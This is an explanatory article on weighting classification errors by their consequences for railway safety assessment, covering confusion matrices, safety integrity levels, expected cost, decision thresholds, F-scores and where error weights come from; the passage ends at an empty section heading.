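# Weighting Classification Errors by Consequence, and Counting Them in High-Dimensional Data

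## What does a safety assessor need to know about a classifier?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might take a photograph of a railway signal and return "stop" or "go". Most modern classifiers are learned, which means that an algorithm derives the rules for sorting from examples instead of engineers writing them. Railway companies would like to use classifiers to read trackside signals and to look for people and obstacles on the line, so that trains can run without drivers. Before that can happen, a safety assessor (an independent expert who checks the evidence that a system is safe enough) has to judge how often the classifier will be wrong and how much harm its mistakes can do.

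### How a classifier learns, and how engineers test it

*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) describes a signal reader of this kind, which engineers from the French railway SNCF and several equipment makers used as their test case. The reader takes one colour camera image, with a box marking where the signal is, and estimates the signal's state. It has to work by day and night and in bad weather, and the signal may be damaged or partly hidden.

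The program receives an image as a list of numbers. The length of that list is the input's dimension, so an image 100 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, with three colour values per pixel, has dimension 30,000.

Each training example has a label giving its true class. The training algorithm runs the model on an example, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, when the two differ. A large neural network has millions or billions of parameters. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that training rarely removes every error on the examples, and that even a perfect score on them would not guarantee a perfect score on new images.

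Performance on the training examples is therefore poor evidence. Engineers instead measure errors on a held-out test set, made up of labelled examples that they use neither to train the classifier nor to choose its settings. This separation is easy to get wrong with railway data. A camera on a moving train records many nearly identical frames of the same signal, and if some land in the training set and others in the test set, the classifier is tested on images almost identical to those used to train it. Picard and colleagues warn that the result will look better than it should.

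The test set must also resemble the operational distribution, which is how often each kind of input will occur where the classifier is used, such as how many signals show "stop" or how many images have low sun or snow in them. Picard and colleagues recommend that each class appear in the data in the same proportion as in operation, and ask developers to justify any departure. They accept that some departures have good reasons, such as making the system more cautious. A test set can also become less representative over time. A new design of signal gantry, introduced after training, is enough to make the old data unrepresentative.

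### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 showing "stop" and 9,000 showing "go". A confusion matrix counts the images by true class and predicted class.

| True class | Classified as "stop" | Classified as "go" |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 995 | 5 |
| Go | 95 | 8,905 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The other two cells contain 100 errors in total, so the error rate, which weights all errors equally, is 1%.

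Those 100 errors are of two kinds. In five cases, the classifier took a stop signal for "go". These are misses, in which something dangerous is classified as harmless, and they are a safety problem because the train may run past the signal into whatever the signal was protecting. The other 95 are false alarms, in which the classifier took "go" for "stop". The train halts unnecessarily and passengers arrive late, which engineers call an availability problem. If there were 95 misses and five false alarms instead, the error rate would still be 1%, but the train would pass stop signals 19 times as often.

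The matrix also shows why the operational distribution matters. This classifier misses 0.5% of stop signals. In the test set, where 10% of signals show "stop", that amounts to five misses in every 10,000 signals. On a line where 30% of signals show "stop", the same miss rate would produce 15.

Statisticians usually call a miss a false negative and a false alarm a false positive, but these names depend on what the program is looking for. Roßbach and Leuschel (2025) point out that, for signs in shunting yards, a false positive for "track free" can lead to a collision, and so can a false negative for "stop". Both are misses in the sense used above. Someone also has to decide what counts as a correct detection. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) discusses a component that looks for runway signs while an aircraft is taxiing. It counts every response to a sign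 that is not fully correct as a miss, including one that draws the box in the wrong place.

With more than two classes, the matrix grows and there are more kinds of error. *Artificial intelligence* (2023), by a working group at EPSF, the French rail safety authority, gives a simple example of an obstacle detector with six possible outputs. If it reports no obstacle, the train carries on. If it reports a human, an animal, a tree or a rock, the train makes an emergency stop. If it reports smoke, the train speeds up to the permitted maximum, because a train that stops beside a fire may catch fire itself.

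This detector can make 30 kinds of error. Twelve of them make no difference to what the train does, because they confuse one reason for braking with another, such as a rock with a tree. Mistaking a person for empty track is dangerous, and mistaking a person for smoke is worse because the train accelerates. EPSF's group concludes that the safety case depends on how far one can trust the answers "no obstacle" and "smoke", not on the overall accuracy of the output.

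### Safety integrity levels and the failure budget

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with automatic systems that must work correctly to keep people safe. The National Academies committee defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given setting. A system counts as safe when its risk is below that level, although no system has zero risk.

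The work begins with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong, ask how bad the consequences would be and what else might prevent them, and derive a limit on how often each safety function may fail dangerously. The standards sort these limits into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The limit is a rate per hour for a function that operates continuously, and a probability per demand for one that has to act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown.

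| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years of continuous running. Railways do require this. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, cite the Copenhagen metro, where the interlocking (the equipment that keeps trains off conflicting routes) is SIL 4 and the door control is SIL 3. Picard and colleagues put railway signalling as a whole at SIL 4. For obstacle detection on driverless freight trains, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, choose SIL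 3 because a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would.

European law has similar figures. According to EPSF, the harmonised design target is 10⁻⁹ per hour where a failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, and 10⁻⁷ per hour for a critical accident. An applicant may use a looser target if it shows that the railway would remain as safe as it is now.

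The safety integrity level (SIL) does not depend on whether the function is a learned classifier. Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that a hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box, so the SIL follows from the consequences of failure. Only the rules for showing that the system meets its SIL may have to change. They add that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it. EPSF's group is rightly more careful on this point. An operator can overrule a warning that looks wrong but has nothing to overrule when the program gives no warning of a real danger, so having a human in the loop helps mostly with false alarms.

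The limit applies to the whole function, so engineers divide the permitted dangerous failures among its parts, such as the camera, the computer and the brakes, and the portions must not add up to more than the total. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that an image classifier in such a system has a maximum failure rate like any other component. Braband and Schäbe propose giving the classifier a portion of the total. The total is 0.1 per demand at SIL 1 and only 0.0001 at SIL 4. In their worked example for SIL 1, the algorithm gets half.

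### Why a learned classifier fits badly

Safety standards distinguish random failures from systematic ones. Hardware fails at random as components wear out, and engineers can estimate how often. Conventional software fails because somebody specified or coded it wrongly, and it fails in the same way whenever the same conditions recur. Engineers call this a systematic fault. Instead of estimating its probability, they follow a prescribed development process, stricter at higher SILs, after which they may treat the remaining faults as negligible. They therefore normally allocate none of the budget for random failures to software.

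In a conventional program, EPSF says, the result will be as expected if the rules are complete, correctly coded and correctly executed. A learned classifier can be correctly coded and executed and still mistake a red light for a green one. EPSF's group, which says it has no expertise in machine learning, traces such errors to three causes. The chosen type of model may be unable to follow the true boundary between "path clear" and everything else, the training data may leave out situations that occur on the line, or the training may stop at parameters that are not the best available. Code review will not find these problems because none of them is a coding mistake.

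Braband and Schäbe conclude that the classifier has a failure probability, and that the assessor must count it against the budget. Two years later, in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (2022), they raised a difficulty. If a classifier gets an image wrong in testing, it will get the same image wrong again in service, and probably similar images too. That looks like a systematic fault, and it is unclear whether one may put a system into service knowing that it fails on certain inputs. They suspect that one will have to tolerate some such errors, and with them a certain rate of hazards.

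A classifier that no longer learns gives the same answer to the same image every time, so the program itself need not involve any randomness. The randomness comes from which images the railway supplies. The error probability therefore depends on both the classifier and the operational distribution, and the same program can have a low error probability on a dry suburban line and a high one in mountain fog.

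Classifiers fall far short of what the standards demand. The National Academies committee compares an error rate of 5%, which it calls excellent on a well-known image benchmark, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues make a similar comparison, using accuracies of 80% to 99%, and report that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. In *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, Alecu and colleagues (2022) worked through one railway and one automotive example and also found performance far from the targets.

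These comparisons give a fair idea of the size of the gap, but they mix units. Accuracy is a share of images and counts misses and false alarms alike, while a SIL limits only dangerous failures, often per hour. Suppose a train meets ten stop signals an hour, with one decision per signal and no other safeguard. Even if the classifier is allotted the full limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, it can miss at most one stop signal in a billion, whereas the invented classifier above misses one in 200.

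### The claim that errors cannot simply be counted

Jens Braband works for Siemens Mobility, which builds signalling systems, and Hendrik Schäbe for TÜV Rheinland, which assesses them. In their 2020 paper, they argue that if a classifier gets one training example wrong, it may also get wrong a whole set of similar inputs around it, and its failure rate in service could be high. An assessor therefore needs either a classifier that makes no mistakes on its training data or a good calculation of its error probability. They write that "we cannot simply count classification errors", which is how such a calculation would normally start. One has to weight the errors by importance, which they say "may be difficult in high-dimensional spaces and big data".

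They don't develop the claim further. Their worked example, which they call academic, sorts objects by a single number and assumes that the type of its distribution is known. They therefore haven't demonstrated the claim, which rests on the judgement of two experienced people. The obstacle detector supports the part about importance well enough, but the part about high dimension and big data needs more argument. The claim also covers several problems that need different tools.

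A safety assessor has to consider false alarms as well as misses, even though a SIL limits only dangerous failures. A program that answers "stop" to every image never misses, but no train would ever move. Misses also differ in severity, since running past a signal into an empty siding is less serious than running past one into the path of an express. Giving each kind of error a weight lets the assessor calculate the average harm per input, but somebody has to set the weights, and people may disagree about them.

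The assessor also needs an upper confidence bound on the probability of an error, which is a value computed from the test data that lies above the true probability with a stated confidence, such as 95%. The observed count is not enough, because a classifier that misses five of 1,000 stop signals could miss a different number in another 1,000, and even zero misses would not prove that the probability is zero. EPSF calls for a maximum probability for each wrong output that could lead to a hazard, and lists as an open question how many tests are needed to establish it.

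High-dimensional data and large datasets make error counts uncertain. An assessor wants to establish that the test images cover the situations the train will meet, but the National Academies committee remarks that coverage is hard even to define for images, because every input is quite far from every other in terms of raw pixels. It is then unclear which untested situations a correct answer on a test image is evidence about. Collecting more images does not solve this by itself, since a million frames may show only a few thousand different signals, and some of their labels will be wrong.

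## Why can a classifier with fewer errors be less safe?

Suppose two classifiers read the same 10,000 signals, of which 1,000 show "stop" and 9,000 show "go".

| Classifier | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.5% |
| B | 2 | 198 | 200 | 2.0% |

B makes four times as many errors as A. It misses 38 fewer stop signals but causes 188 more needless stops. Which classifier is better depends on how bad a missed signal is compared with a needless stop.

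Suppose a false alarm has weight 1 and a miss has weight *c*. A's errors then have a total weight of 40*c* + 10, and B's have 2*c* + 198. The totals are equal when *c* is about 4.9, so B is better whenever a miss is worse than about five false alarms. People may disagree about the exact value of *c*, but few would call running past a stop signal only four times as bad as a needless stop. A rough estimate of *c* is therefore enough to rank B above A, even though B makes more errors.

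### Expected cost

The expected cost is the average cost per input. For the signal reader it has two terms:

expected cost = (share of "stop" signals × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (share of "go" signals × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose 10% of signals are stop signals. Classifier A misses 4% of them and raises a false alarm at 0.11% of "go" signals. Classifier B misses only 0.2% of stop signals but raises a false alarm at 2.2% of "go" signals. A makes about a quarter as many errors as B. But if a miss counts as 100 units of harm and a false alarm as 1, A's expected harm is 0.401 per signal, about ten times B's 0.040.

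With more classes, the sum has more terms. The six-output obstacle detector that EPSF described would need a cost matrix of 36 cells. The six cells for correct answers and the twelve for harmless confusions would hold zeros. The cell for a person mistaken for smoke would hold one of the largest numbers.

If every error costs 1, the expected cost is just the error rate. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows that another popular measure, the balanced error rate, also implies a cost matrix. It averages the error rates of the individual classes, which makes each error's cost inversely proportional to how common the true class is. With nine "go" signals for every "stop" signal, a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm. B does better on this measure, at 1.2% against 2.1%, but the factor of nine comes only from the make-up of the test set, not from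 what happens when a train passes a stop signal.

Class frequencies enter the formula separately from the miss and false alarm rates. Ferrer points out that this lets an evaluator take the rates from the test set and the frequencies from the place where the system will be used, without resampling data. On a line where 30% of signals show "stop", B is better if a miss is more than 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, but on a line where only 1% do, a miss has to be more than 54 times as bad. This assumes that both classifiers keep their miss and false alarm rates on the new line, which would be wrong if, say, that line had much more fog.

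An expected cost of 0.401 means little by itself, because doubling all the costs would double it. Ferrer therefore divides it by the expected cost of the best fixed answer, which is the best a program could do without looking at the image. At a miss cost of 100, the best fixed answer is always "stop", which produces 9,000 false alarms and costs 0.9 per signal. Dividing by 0.9 gives A a score of 0.45 and B a score of 0.04. A score above 1 means that the classifier does more harm than the fixed answer. A's score reaches 1 when a miss costs about 225 times as much as a false alarm, even though A reads 99.5% of signals correctly. B's score reaches 1 when a miss costs about 4,400 times as much.

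The costs above assign zero to every correct answer, even though a train that halts at a real stop signal loses time, because no classifier could avoid that delay. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) warns against measuring different cells of a cost matrix from different baselines, using a well-known table of loan decisions in which refusing a good customer costs 1, approving a bad one costs 5, and correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged, so in cash terms refusing a good customer should cost the same as refusing a bad one. The table still ranks classifiers correctly on a fixed set of applicants, because it measures how far each decision falls short of the best one for that applicant. But its totals are not cash flows, so comparing them across different sets of applicants is misleading. The signal costs have the same limitation.

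### From costs to a threshold

Many classifiers first compute a probability for each class, then use those probabilities to choose an answer in a separate step. Elkan's rule for that step is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost.

Let *p* be the probability that a signal shows "stop", and let a miss cost 100 and a false alarm 1. The answer "go" is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is 100*p*. The answer "stop" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*. "Go" is cheaper only if 100*p* < 1 − *p*, which means that *p* must be below 1/101, or just under 1%. In general:

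threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

An image with a 5% probability of "stop" very likely shows "go". The classifier should still answer "stop" if missing a "stop" counts as a loss of 100 and stopping needlessly as a loss of 1, because the expected loss is then 5 for "go" and 0.95 for "stop". Treating both errors as equally serious gives a threshold of 0.5, which is also the default in common software. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the widely used machine learning library scikit-learn, warns that this default is probably not the best for the user's task.

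The probability depends on how common each class is, and Elkan derived a formula for correcting it when the class frequencies change. The simplest way to apply the formula is to convert the probability to odds and multiply by the ratio of the new class odds to the old. Suppose a classifier trained on a line where 10% of signals show "stop" gives an image a 0.8% probability of "stop". That is below the threshold of 1/101, so the answer is "go". On a line where 30% of signals show "stop", the odds rise by a factor of about 3.9 and the probability becomes 3.0%, so the answer for the same image changes to "stop". The correction assumes that signals of each class look the same on both lines.

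Engineers can also build the costs into training by changing the balance of the examples. Under Elkan's theorem, they can move the threshold from 0.5 to 1/101 by keeping one in every 100 "go" images, which would leave 90 of 9,000, or by giving each one a hundredth of the weight. Elkan recommends training on the data as they stand and applying the costs afterwards, because rebalancing has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn. An early experiment suggests that the choice of method may not matter much. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, compared resampling, moving the threshold and adjusting the cost matrix, and found that all of them produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots the share of dangerous cases caught against the false alarm rate. Moving the threshold to catch more dangerous cases moves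 the classifier along its curve and raises more false alarms, whereas a classifier that is better at telling the classes apart has a higher curve.

A threshold of 1/101 requires accurate probabilities, because the program must distinguish a 0.5% chance of "stop" from a 2% chance, and some classifiers do this badly. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features of an input as independent, tends to rank examples correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. It is then better to choose the threshold by testing different values on separate data. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos recommend judging probabilities with proper scoring rules, which are penalties that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true probability. The usual calibration measures check whether, for example, events given a 10% probability happen 10% of the time.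 Ferrer and Ramos consider these measures useful for diagnosis during development but not for assessing performance.

### A robot that learned to be more cautious

A study of robot navigation shows how easily one can mistake a shift in the threshold for a better classifier. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, simulated 2,000 trips by a wheeled robot across a square arena with eight round obstacles. A classifier used one second of motion and sensor data to predict whether something would go wrong in the next five seconds. Straying more than three metres from the direct path had a weight of 1, coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle had a weight of 5, and a collision had a weight of 25. The main simulation produced no collisions, so near-misses were its most serious events.

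Ferzana first trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with weights that only balanced the two classes, and then tried moving its threshold. The next version gave each training example a fixed weight, which was higher for failures with a higher cost. An adaptive version also raised the weight when the robot was moving fast, was close to an obstacle or had unreliable sensor readings. "Missed cost" is the total cost of the failures that the classifier did not predict.

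| Method | Near-misses predicted | Missed cost | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced classes | 85.1% | 1,940 | 14.3% |
| Threshold moved | 91.8% | 1,044 | 23.7% |
| Fixed cost weights | 98.5% | 313 | 33.3% |
| Adaptive cost weights | 99.8% | 82 | 49.9% |

The adaptive weights cut the missed cost from 313 to 82, but they made the classifier raise an alarm in half of all harmless situations. When Ferzana set the thresholds so that both weighted versions had a false alarm rate of about 33%, their missed costs were 318 and 306. As Ferzana notes, nearly all of the improvement had come from moving along the ROC curve.

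Missed cost also leaves out the cost of false alarms. The figures are averages over five test portions with about 6,000 harmless windows each, so the adaptive version raised roughly 1,000 more false alarms per portion to reduce missed cost by 231 units. Ferzana had discarded most of the harmless windows before testing, and they were about nine times as common in the full simulation. At that frequency, the adaptive version has a lower total cost than the fixed one only if a near-miss is at least about 200 times as bad as a false alarm. A near-miss may be that bad for some robots, but the drop in missed cost from 313 to 82 is not evidence that it is.

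A better model helped far more than the weights did. XGBoost, which combines hundreds of small decision trees, had a missed cost of 24 without any cost weights, and 98% of its alarms were correct. In an additional simulation that did include collisions, the adaptive weights raised the share of collisions that the logistic regression predicted from 96.6% to 98.4%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 41% to 80%. Ferzana considers the fixed weights more practical for most uses.

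### When two misses are not equally bad

So far every miss has counted as equally harmful, but on a real railway some misses are worse than others. Elkan gives a financial example in which approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. When harm varies between misses, the confusion matrix doesn't determine the total harm, because two classifiers with ten misses each can differ greatly in the harm they do.

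Give each example a weight *w*, the cost of getting it wrong, and let *e* be 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. The plain error rate is the mean of *e*. The weighted error rate is the share of the total weight that lies on misclassified examples, or mean(*we*) / mean(*w*). The covariance of *w* and *e*, which measures whether they rise and fall together, is mean(*we*) − mean(*w*) × mean(*e*). Dividing it by mean(*w*) gives an identity:

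weighted error rate − plain error rate = covariance(*w*, *e*) / mean(*w*)

The plain and weighted error rates therefore differ only if errors are more or less common on heavily weighted examples. Suppose 100 stop signals are on a main line, with weight 10, and 900 are on sidings, with weight 1. A classifier that misses ten of the 1,000 signals has a plain miss rate of 1%. If one miss is on the main line and nine are on sidings, in proportion to the number of signals on each, the weighted rate is also 1%. If all ten are on sidings, the weighted rate falls to 0.5%, and if all ten are on the main line, it rises to 5.3%.

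The same identity explains why A is less safe than B despite making fewer errors. With a weight of 100 on each "stop" signal and 1 on each "go" signal, the average weight is 10.9. A's errors have an average weight of 80, so its weighted error rate is 3.7%, compared with a plain rate of 0.5%. B's errors have an average weight of 2, so its weighted rate is 0.4%, compared with a plain rate of 2%. If both classifiers' errors were unrelated to the weights, the plain error rate would rank them correctly, but the total harm would still depend on the average weight. A classifier that misses 1% of signals does ten times the damage if every miss is ten times as bad, although its plain and weighted error rates both stay at 1%.

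Two studies from 2026 measured this difference and got quite different results. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) gave each example a cost based on how clear-cut it was. Their largest dataset holds 1.8 million online comments that several people had each judged toxic or not. The cost of a comment is the logarithm of (majority votes + 1) / (minority votes + 1), so a 10 to 0 vote gives 2.4 and a 6 to 4 vote gives 0.34. They call the weighted error rate "normalised excess cost". It divides by the cost of getting everything wrong, whereas Ferrer's normalised expected cost divides by the cost of the best fixed answer.

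| Data | Error rate | Normalised excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Injured turkeys in barn camera images | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| High blood pressure in survey data | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| Wild or cultivated plants in photographs | 11.7% | 10.4% |

The weighted rate was lower on all four, so the classifiers made most of their errors on low-weight examples. For the comments, an average error had only a third of the average weight. This is encouraging for content moderation but is little evidence of safety, because the weights measure how far people agree and not how much harm an error does. People disagree most about images that are hard to read, and classifiers tend to fail on those as well, so weights of this kind almost guarantee a lower weighted rate. Annotators might split 6 to 4 on an image of a person on the track in thick fog, and missing that person would then get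 a low weight. Kang and Mussmann assume that the more people agree on an example, the more important it is, and warn that calling ambiguous cases "low-cost" could serve as an excuse for poor performance on them.

The weights also changed the size of the error rate more than they changed how the methods ranked. Rankings by normalised excess cost and by plain error rate had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.98. Training with the weights did not reliably help. It cut the weighted error rate by 14.5% on the turkey images, raised it by 6.6% on the plants, and had negligible effects on the comments and the blood pressure data. Kang and Mussmann suspect that weighted training works only when the seriousness of an error can be predicted from the input, since it clearly helped on artificial data that they had built that way.

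*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 150 questions about UK building regulations, with weights closer to physical harm. It tests a system that looks up answers to the questions, in some runs with false documents planted among the real ones. The identity holds for any set of right and wrong answers, so it applies here even though the system is not a classifier. Questions about life safety, such as the width of an escape stair, have a weight of 3, questions about compliance or property 2, and general questions 1. On average the weighted error rate was only 0.005, or half a percentage point, above the unweighted rate, and in 87 of 95 cases the uncertainty interval for the difference included zero.

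This result is weak evidence about whether errors track severity, because the weighted rate could not have risen far above the plain rate on this benchmark. The weighted rate can exceed the plain rate by at most the ratio of the largest weight to the average weight, and 93 of the 150 questions had the largest weight. As He calculates, that ratio is 1.166, so the weighted rate could have been at most about 17% higher. Even if a life-safety question had counted a million times as much as any other, the limit would have been only about 61%, because such questions make up 62% of the benchmark. The weights were also unreliable, since a second, blind rating agreed with the first on just 91 questions. The limit can be much higher for a track camera. If one image in 10,000 contains a person and those images carry nearly all the weight, the weighted error rate can be thousands of times the plain one.

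*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) examined how extreme the weights must be before averages stop working, using simulated decisions about telephone customers who might leave. It compared the true total cost, based on each customer's own value, with an estimate that gave every miss the same average cost. The two measures ranked the simulated outcomes similarly in most settings, but the rankings differed when 2% of customers or fewer brought in 60% or more of the revenue. The errors in this simulation fell on customers at random, so it shows only the effect of chance when a few examples have most of the total weight. Averages could fail with much milder weights if a classifier is systematically worse on the heavily weighted examples, for instance because people on the track are rare in its training data.

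### Why not use an F-score?

Researchers have long known that the error rate can mislead, and they often report other measures instead. The most popular is probably the F-score. It combines precision, the share of "stop" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of stop signals that the classifier catches. F1 treats precision and recall alike, and F2 gives recall more importance. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, measures how closely the answers agree with the true classes, with 1 for perfect agreement. For the two signal readers they give these results:

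| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.5% | 2.0% | A |
| F1 | 0.975 | 0.909 | A |
| F2 | 0.966 | 0.960 | A |
| MCC | 0.972 | 0.902 | A |
| Expected cost, with a miss at 100 | 0.401 | 0.040 | B |

An assessor who switched from the error rate to any of these three measures would still pick A, the classifier that misses 40 stop signals. A scores slightly higher than B even on F2. Ferrer shows that one minus the F-score is a fraction with an expected cost as its numerator. For F2, that cost counts a miss as four false alarms, which is too few to favor B, since B becomes the better classifier only at 4.9.

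The bottom of the fraction causes a different problem, because it grows with the number of inputs that the classifier assigns to the class of interest, rightly or wrongly. Ferrer gives an example with 500 inputs of each class and three classifiers that each make 250 errors. If both kinds of error have the same cost, the three classifiers are equally good. Yet F1 is 0.80 for the one that makes only false alarms, 0.75 for the one that makes both errors equally often, and 0.67 for the one that makes only misses. MCC is 0.58, 0.50 and 0.58, so it is higher when all the errors are of one kind, whichever kind that is. If false alarms are preferable to misses, giving misses a higher cost makes that preference explicit. The published version of this work, *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (Ferrer, 2025), concludes that the expected cost is more general than these measures, easier to interpret and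 adaptable to any application. A guide for practitioners, *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024), likewise recommends it for all classification tasks and advises against F-scores and MCC.

Lombardo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying business costs. They propose "weighted accuracy", which is one minus the weighted error rate, and prove that it ranks classifiers exactly as total cost does when each kind of error has a fixed cost. Weighted accuracy is 96.3% for A and 99.6% for B. They also show that correcting for unequal class sizes, as many measures and training methods do, gives the right ranking in general only if the error costs are inversely proportional to the class sizes. In their tests on customer and loan data, MCC and similar measures tracked total cost well when the costs were near that ratio and poorly otherwise, while weighted accuracy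 tracked it at almost every ratio.

They also estimated how much money a company would lose by using the wrong measure to choose a model, and found large losses for F1 and MCC in some settings. But these estimates rest on an odd set of candidate models. Under the paper's formula, a model that raises false alarms on 50% of harmless cases catches only 25% of the dangerous ones, which is worse than guessing. The best candidates are then models that always give the same answer, so we can learn little from the losses about choosing between useful classifiers.

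Nobody knows the costs of errors exactly, but expected cost can take that uncertainty into account. An F-score does not avoid the problem, because it contains a trade-off between misses and false alarms that nobody chose for the task. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* describes ways to train a classifier on the average over a range of possible costs. For comparing A with B, with the cost of a false alarm fixed at 1, only the mean of the plausible miss costs matters, so someone who thinks that 10 and 1,000 are equally likely should use 505.

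A more serious difficulty is that expected cost adds up errors as if each one did its damage separately. One needless stop delays a train by a few minutes, but 9,000 would close the line, which is surely worse than 9,000 short delays. Adding up errors also lets fewer false alarms offset more misses. At a miss cost of 100, a classifier C with three misses and no false alarms has a total cost of 300, against B's 398, so C is better by expected cost although it misses one more stop signal. A railway might accept that exchange, but a safety integrity level does not allow it, because it limits only dangerous failures. If the failure budget permits two misses per 1,000 stop signals, C fails and B just passes, assuming the test results equal the true rates. An assessor therefore has to check the limit on misses first, and can use expected cost only to choose among the classifiers that meet it.

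## Where do the weights come from, and what if people disagree about them?

In the examples so far, a missed signal usually had a weight of 100 and a needless stop a weight of 1, because those numbers are convenient. In a real assessment, somebody often chooses the weights directly or derives them from a safety standard or from a tree showing how the classes are related. Assessors can also show people individual errors and ask how bad they are. These methods can give very different weights, but the differences do not always change which classifier is best.

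### Costs that somebody writes down

FungiCLEF is an annual competition in which programs identify mushrooms from photographs. In *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*, the organisers, Picek, Šulc and Matas (2024), describe three ways of scoring the entries. The first counts every wrong species as 1. The second counts only errors about whether the mushroom is safe to eat. Calling a poisonous species edible adds 100, calling an edible one poisonous adds 1, and confusing two edible species adds nothing. The third, used for the official ranking, is the sum of the first two. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) uses the same weights in a larger benchmark with about 350,000 observations.

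Experts on fungi checked the species labels, but the weight of 100 came from the organisers, who work on computer vision and give no reason for it. The threshold formula can help check whether such a number is sensible. With weights of 100 and 1, a program should call a mushroom edible whenever the chance that it is poisonous is below 1/101, or about 1%. Somebody who ate a hundred mushrooms just under that limit would be poisoned about once on average. The same weight also applies to very different poisonings, because the FungiTastic data have only two categories, with all non-edible species in the poisonous one.

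A sister competition on snakes has even milder penalties. According to ImageCLEF, which hosts the rules, the penalty is 5 for calling a venomous snake harmless, 2 for calling a harmless one venomous, and 1 for confusing two harmless species. If the program can name the right species within each group, it should call a snake harmless whenever the chance that it is venomous is below 2/7, or about 29%. The organisers admit that their solution is not perfect and that they chose the numbers "to illustrate a higher cost". That is reasonable for a competition, but the numbers are not suitable for a safety case.

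The choice of weights decided who won the mushroom competition. *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning* (Chiu, Heil and colleagues, 2024) lists the top two entries' scores on the public test set. The last column below shows what would have happened if the organisers had halved both weights for poison errors, to 50 and 0.5.

| Entry | Accuracy | Species errors | Poison cost | Total | Total with poison costs halved |
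|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team IES | 70.8% | 0.292 | 0.070 | 0.362 | 0.327 |
| Jack Etheredge | 76.1% | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.407 | 0.323 |

IES won with a less accurate program than Etheredge's. IES had added a step that avoids naming an edible species when there is a significant chance that the mushroom is poisonous. If the weights for confusing poisonous and edible species had been about 54% of their actual level, the two entries would have tied, and below that Etheredge would have won. A benchmark doesn't have to set the same weights for everybody, and FungiTastic's *Cost-sensitive Classification* page tells users that they may define their own.

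The threshold formula can also be used in reverse, to infer people's weights from the probability at which they would act. One can ask a train driver how likely it must be that somebody is on the track before they would brake, instead of how many needless stops are as bad as hitting a person. If the answer is a probability *t*, it implies that a miss is as bad as (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms. Braking at a one-in-100 chance implies a weight of 99 false alarms, and braking at one in 1,000 implies 999. Most people find this question easier to answer, but few have a good feel for the difference between such small probabilities, so their answers may still be off by a factor of ten.

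Doctors also supplied the weights for the 2020 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, a competition in reading electrocardiograms. It scored 27 diagnoses with a matrix that gave partial credit for some wrong answers, and gave more credit when cardiologists judged that the misdiagnosis would lead to similar treatment or outcomes. The organisers then scaled the total so that a perfect program scored 1 and a program that always answered "normal" scored 0. Asking experts which errors have similar consequences suits them better than asking them to make up a number, and it uses knowledge that computer scientists don't have. But the experts' answers apply to the treatments available when they gave them.

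### Weights from safety standards

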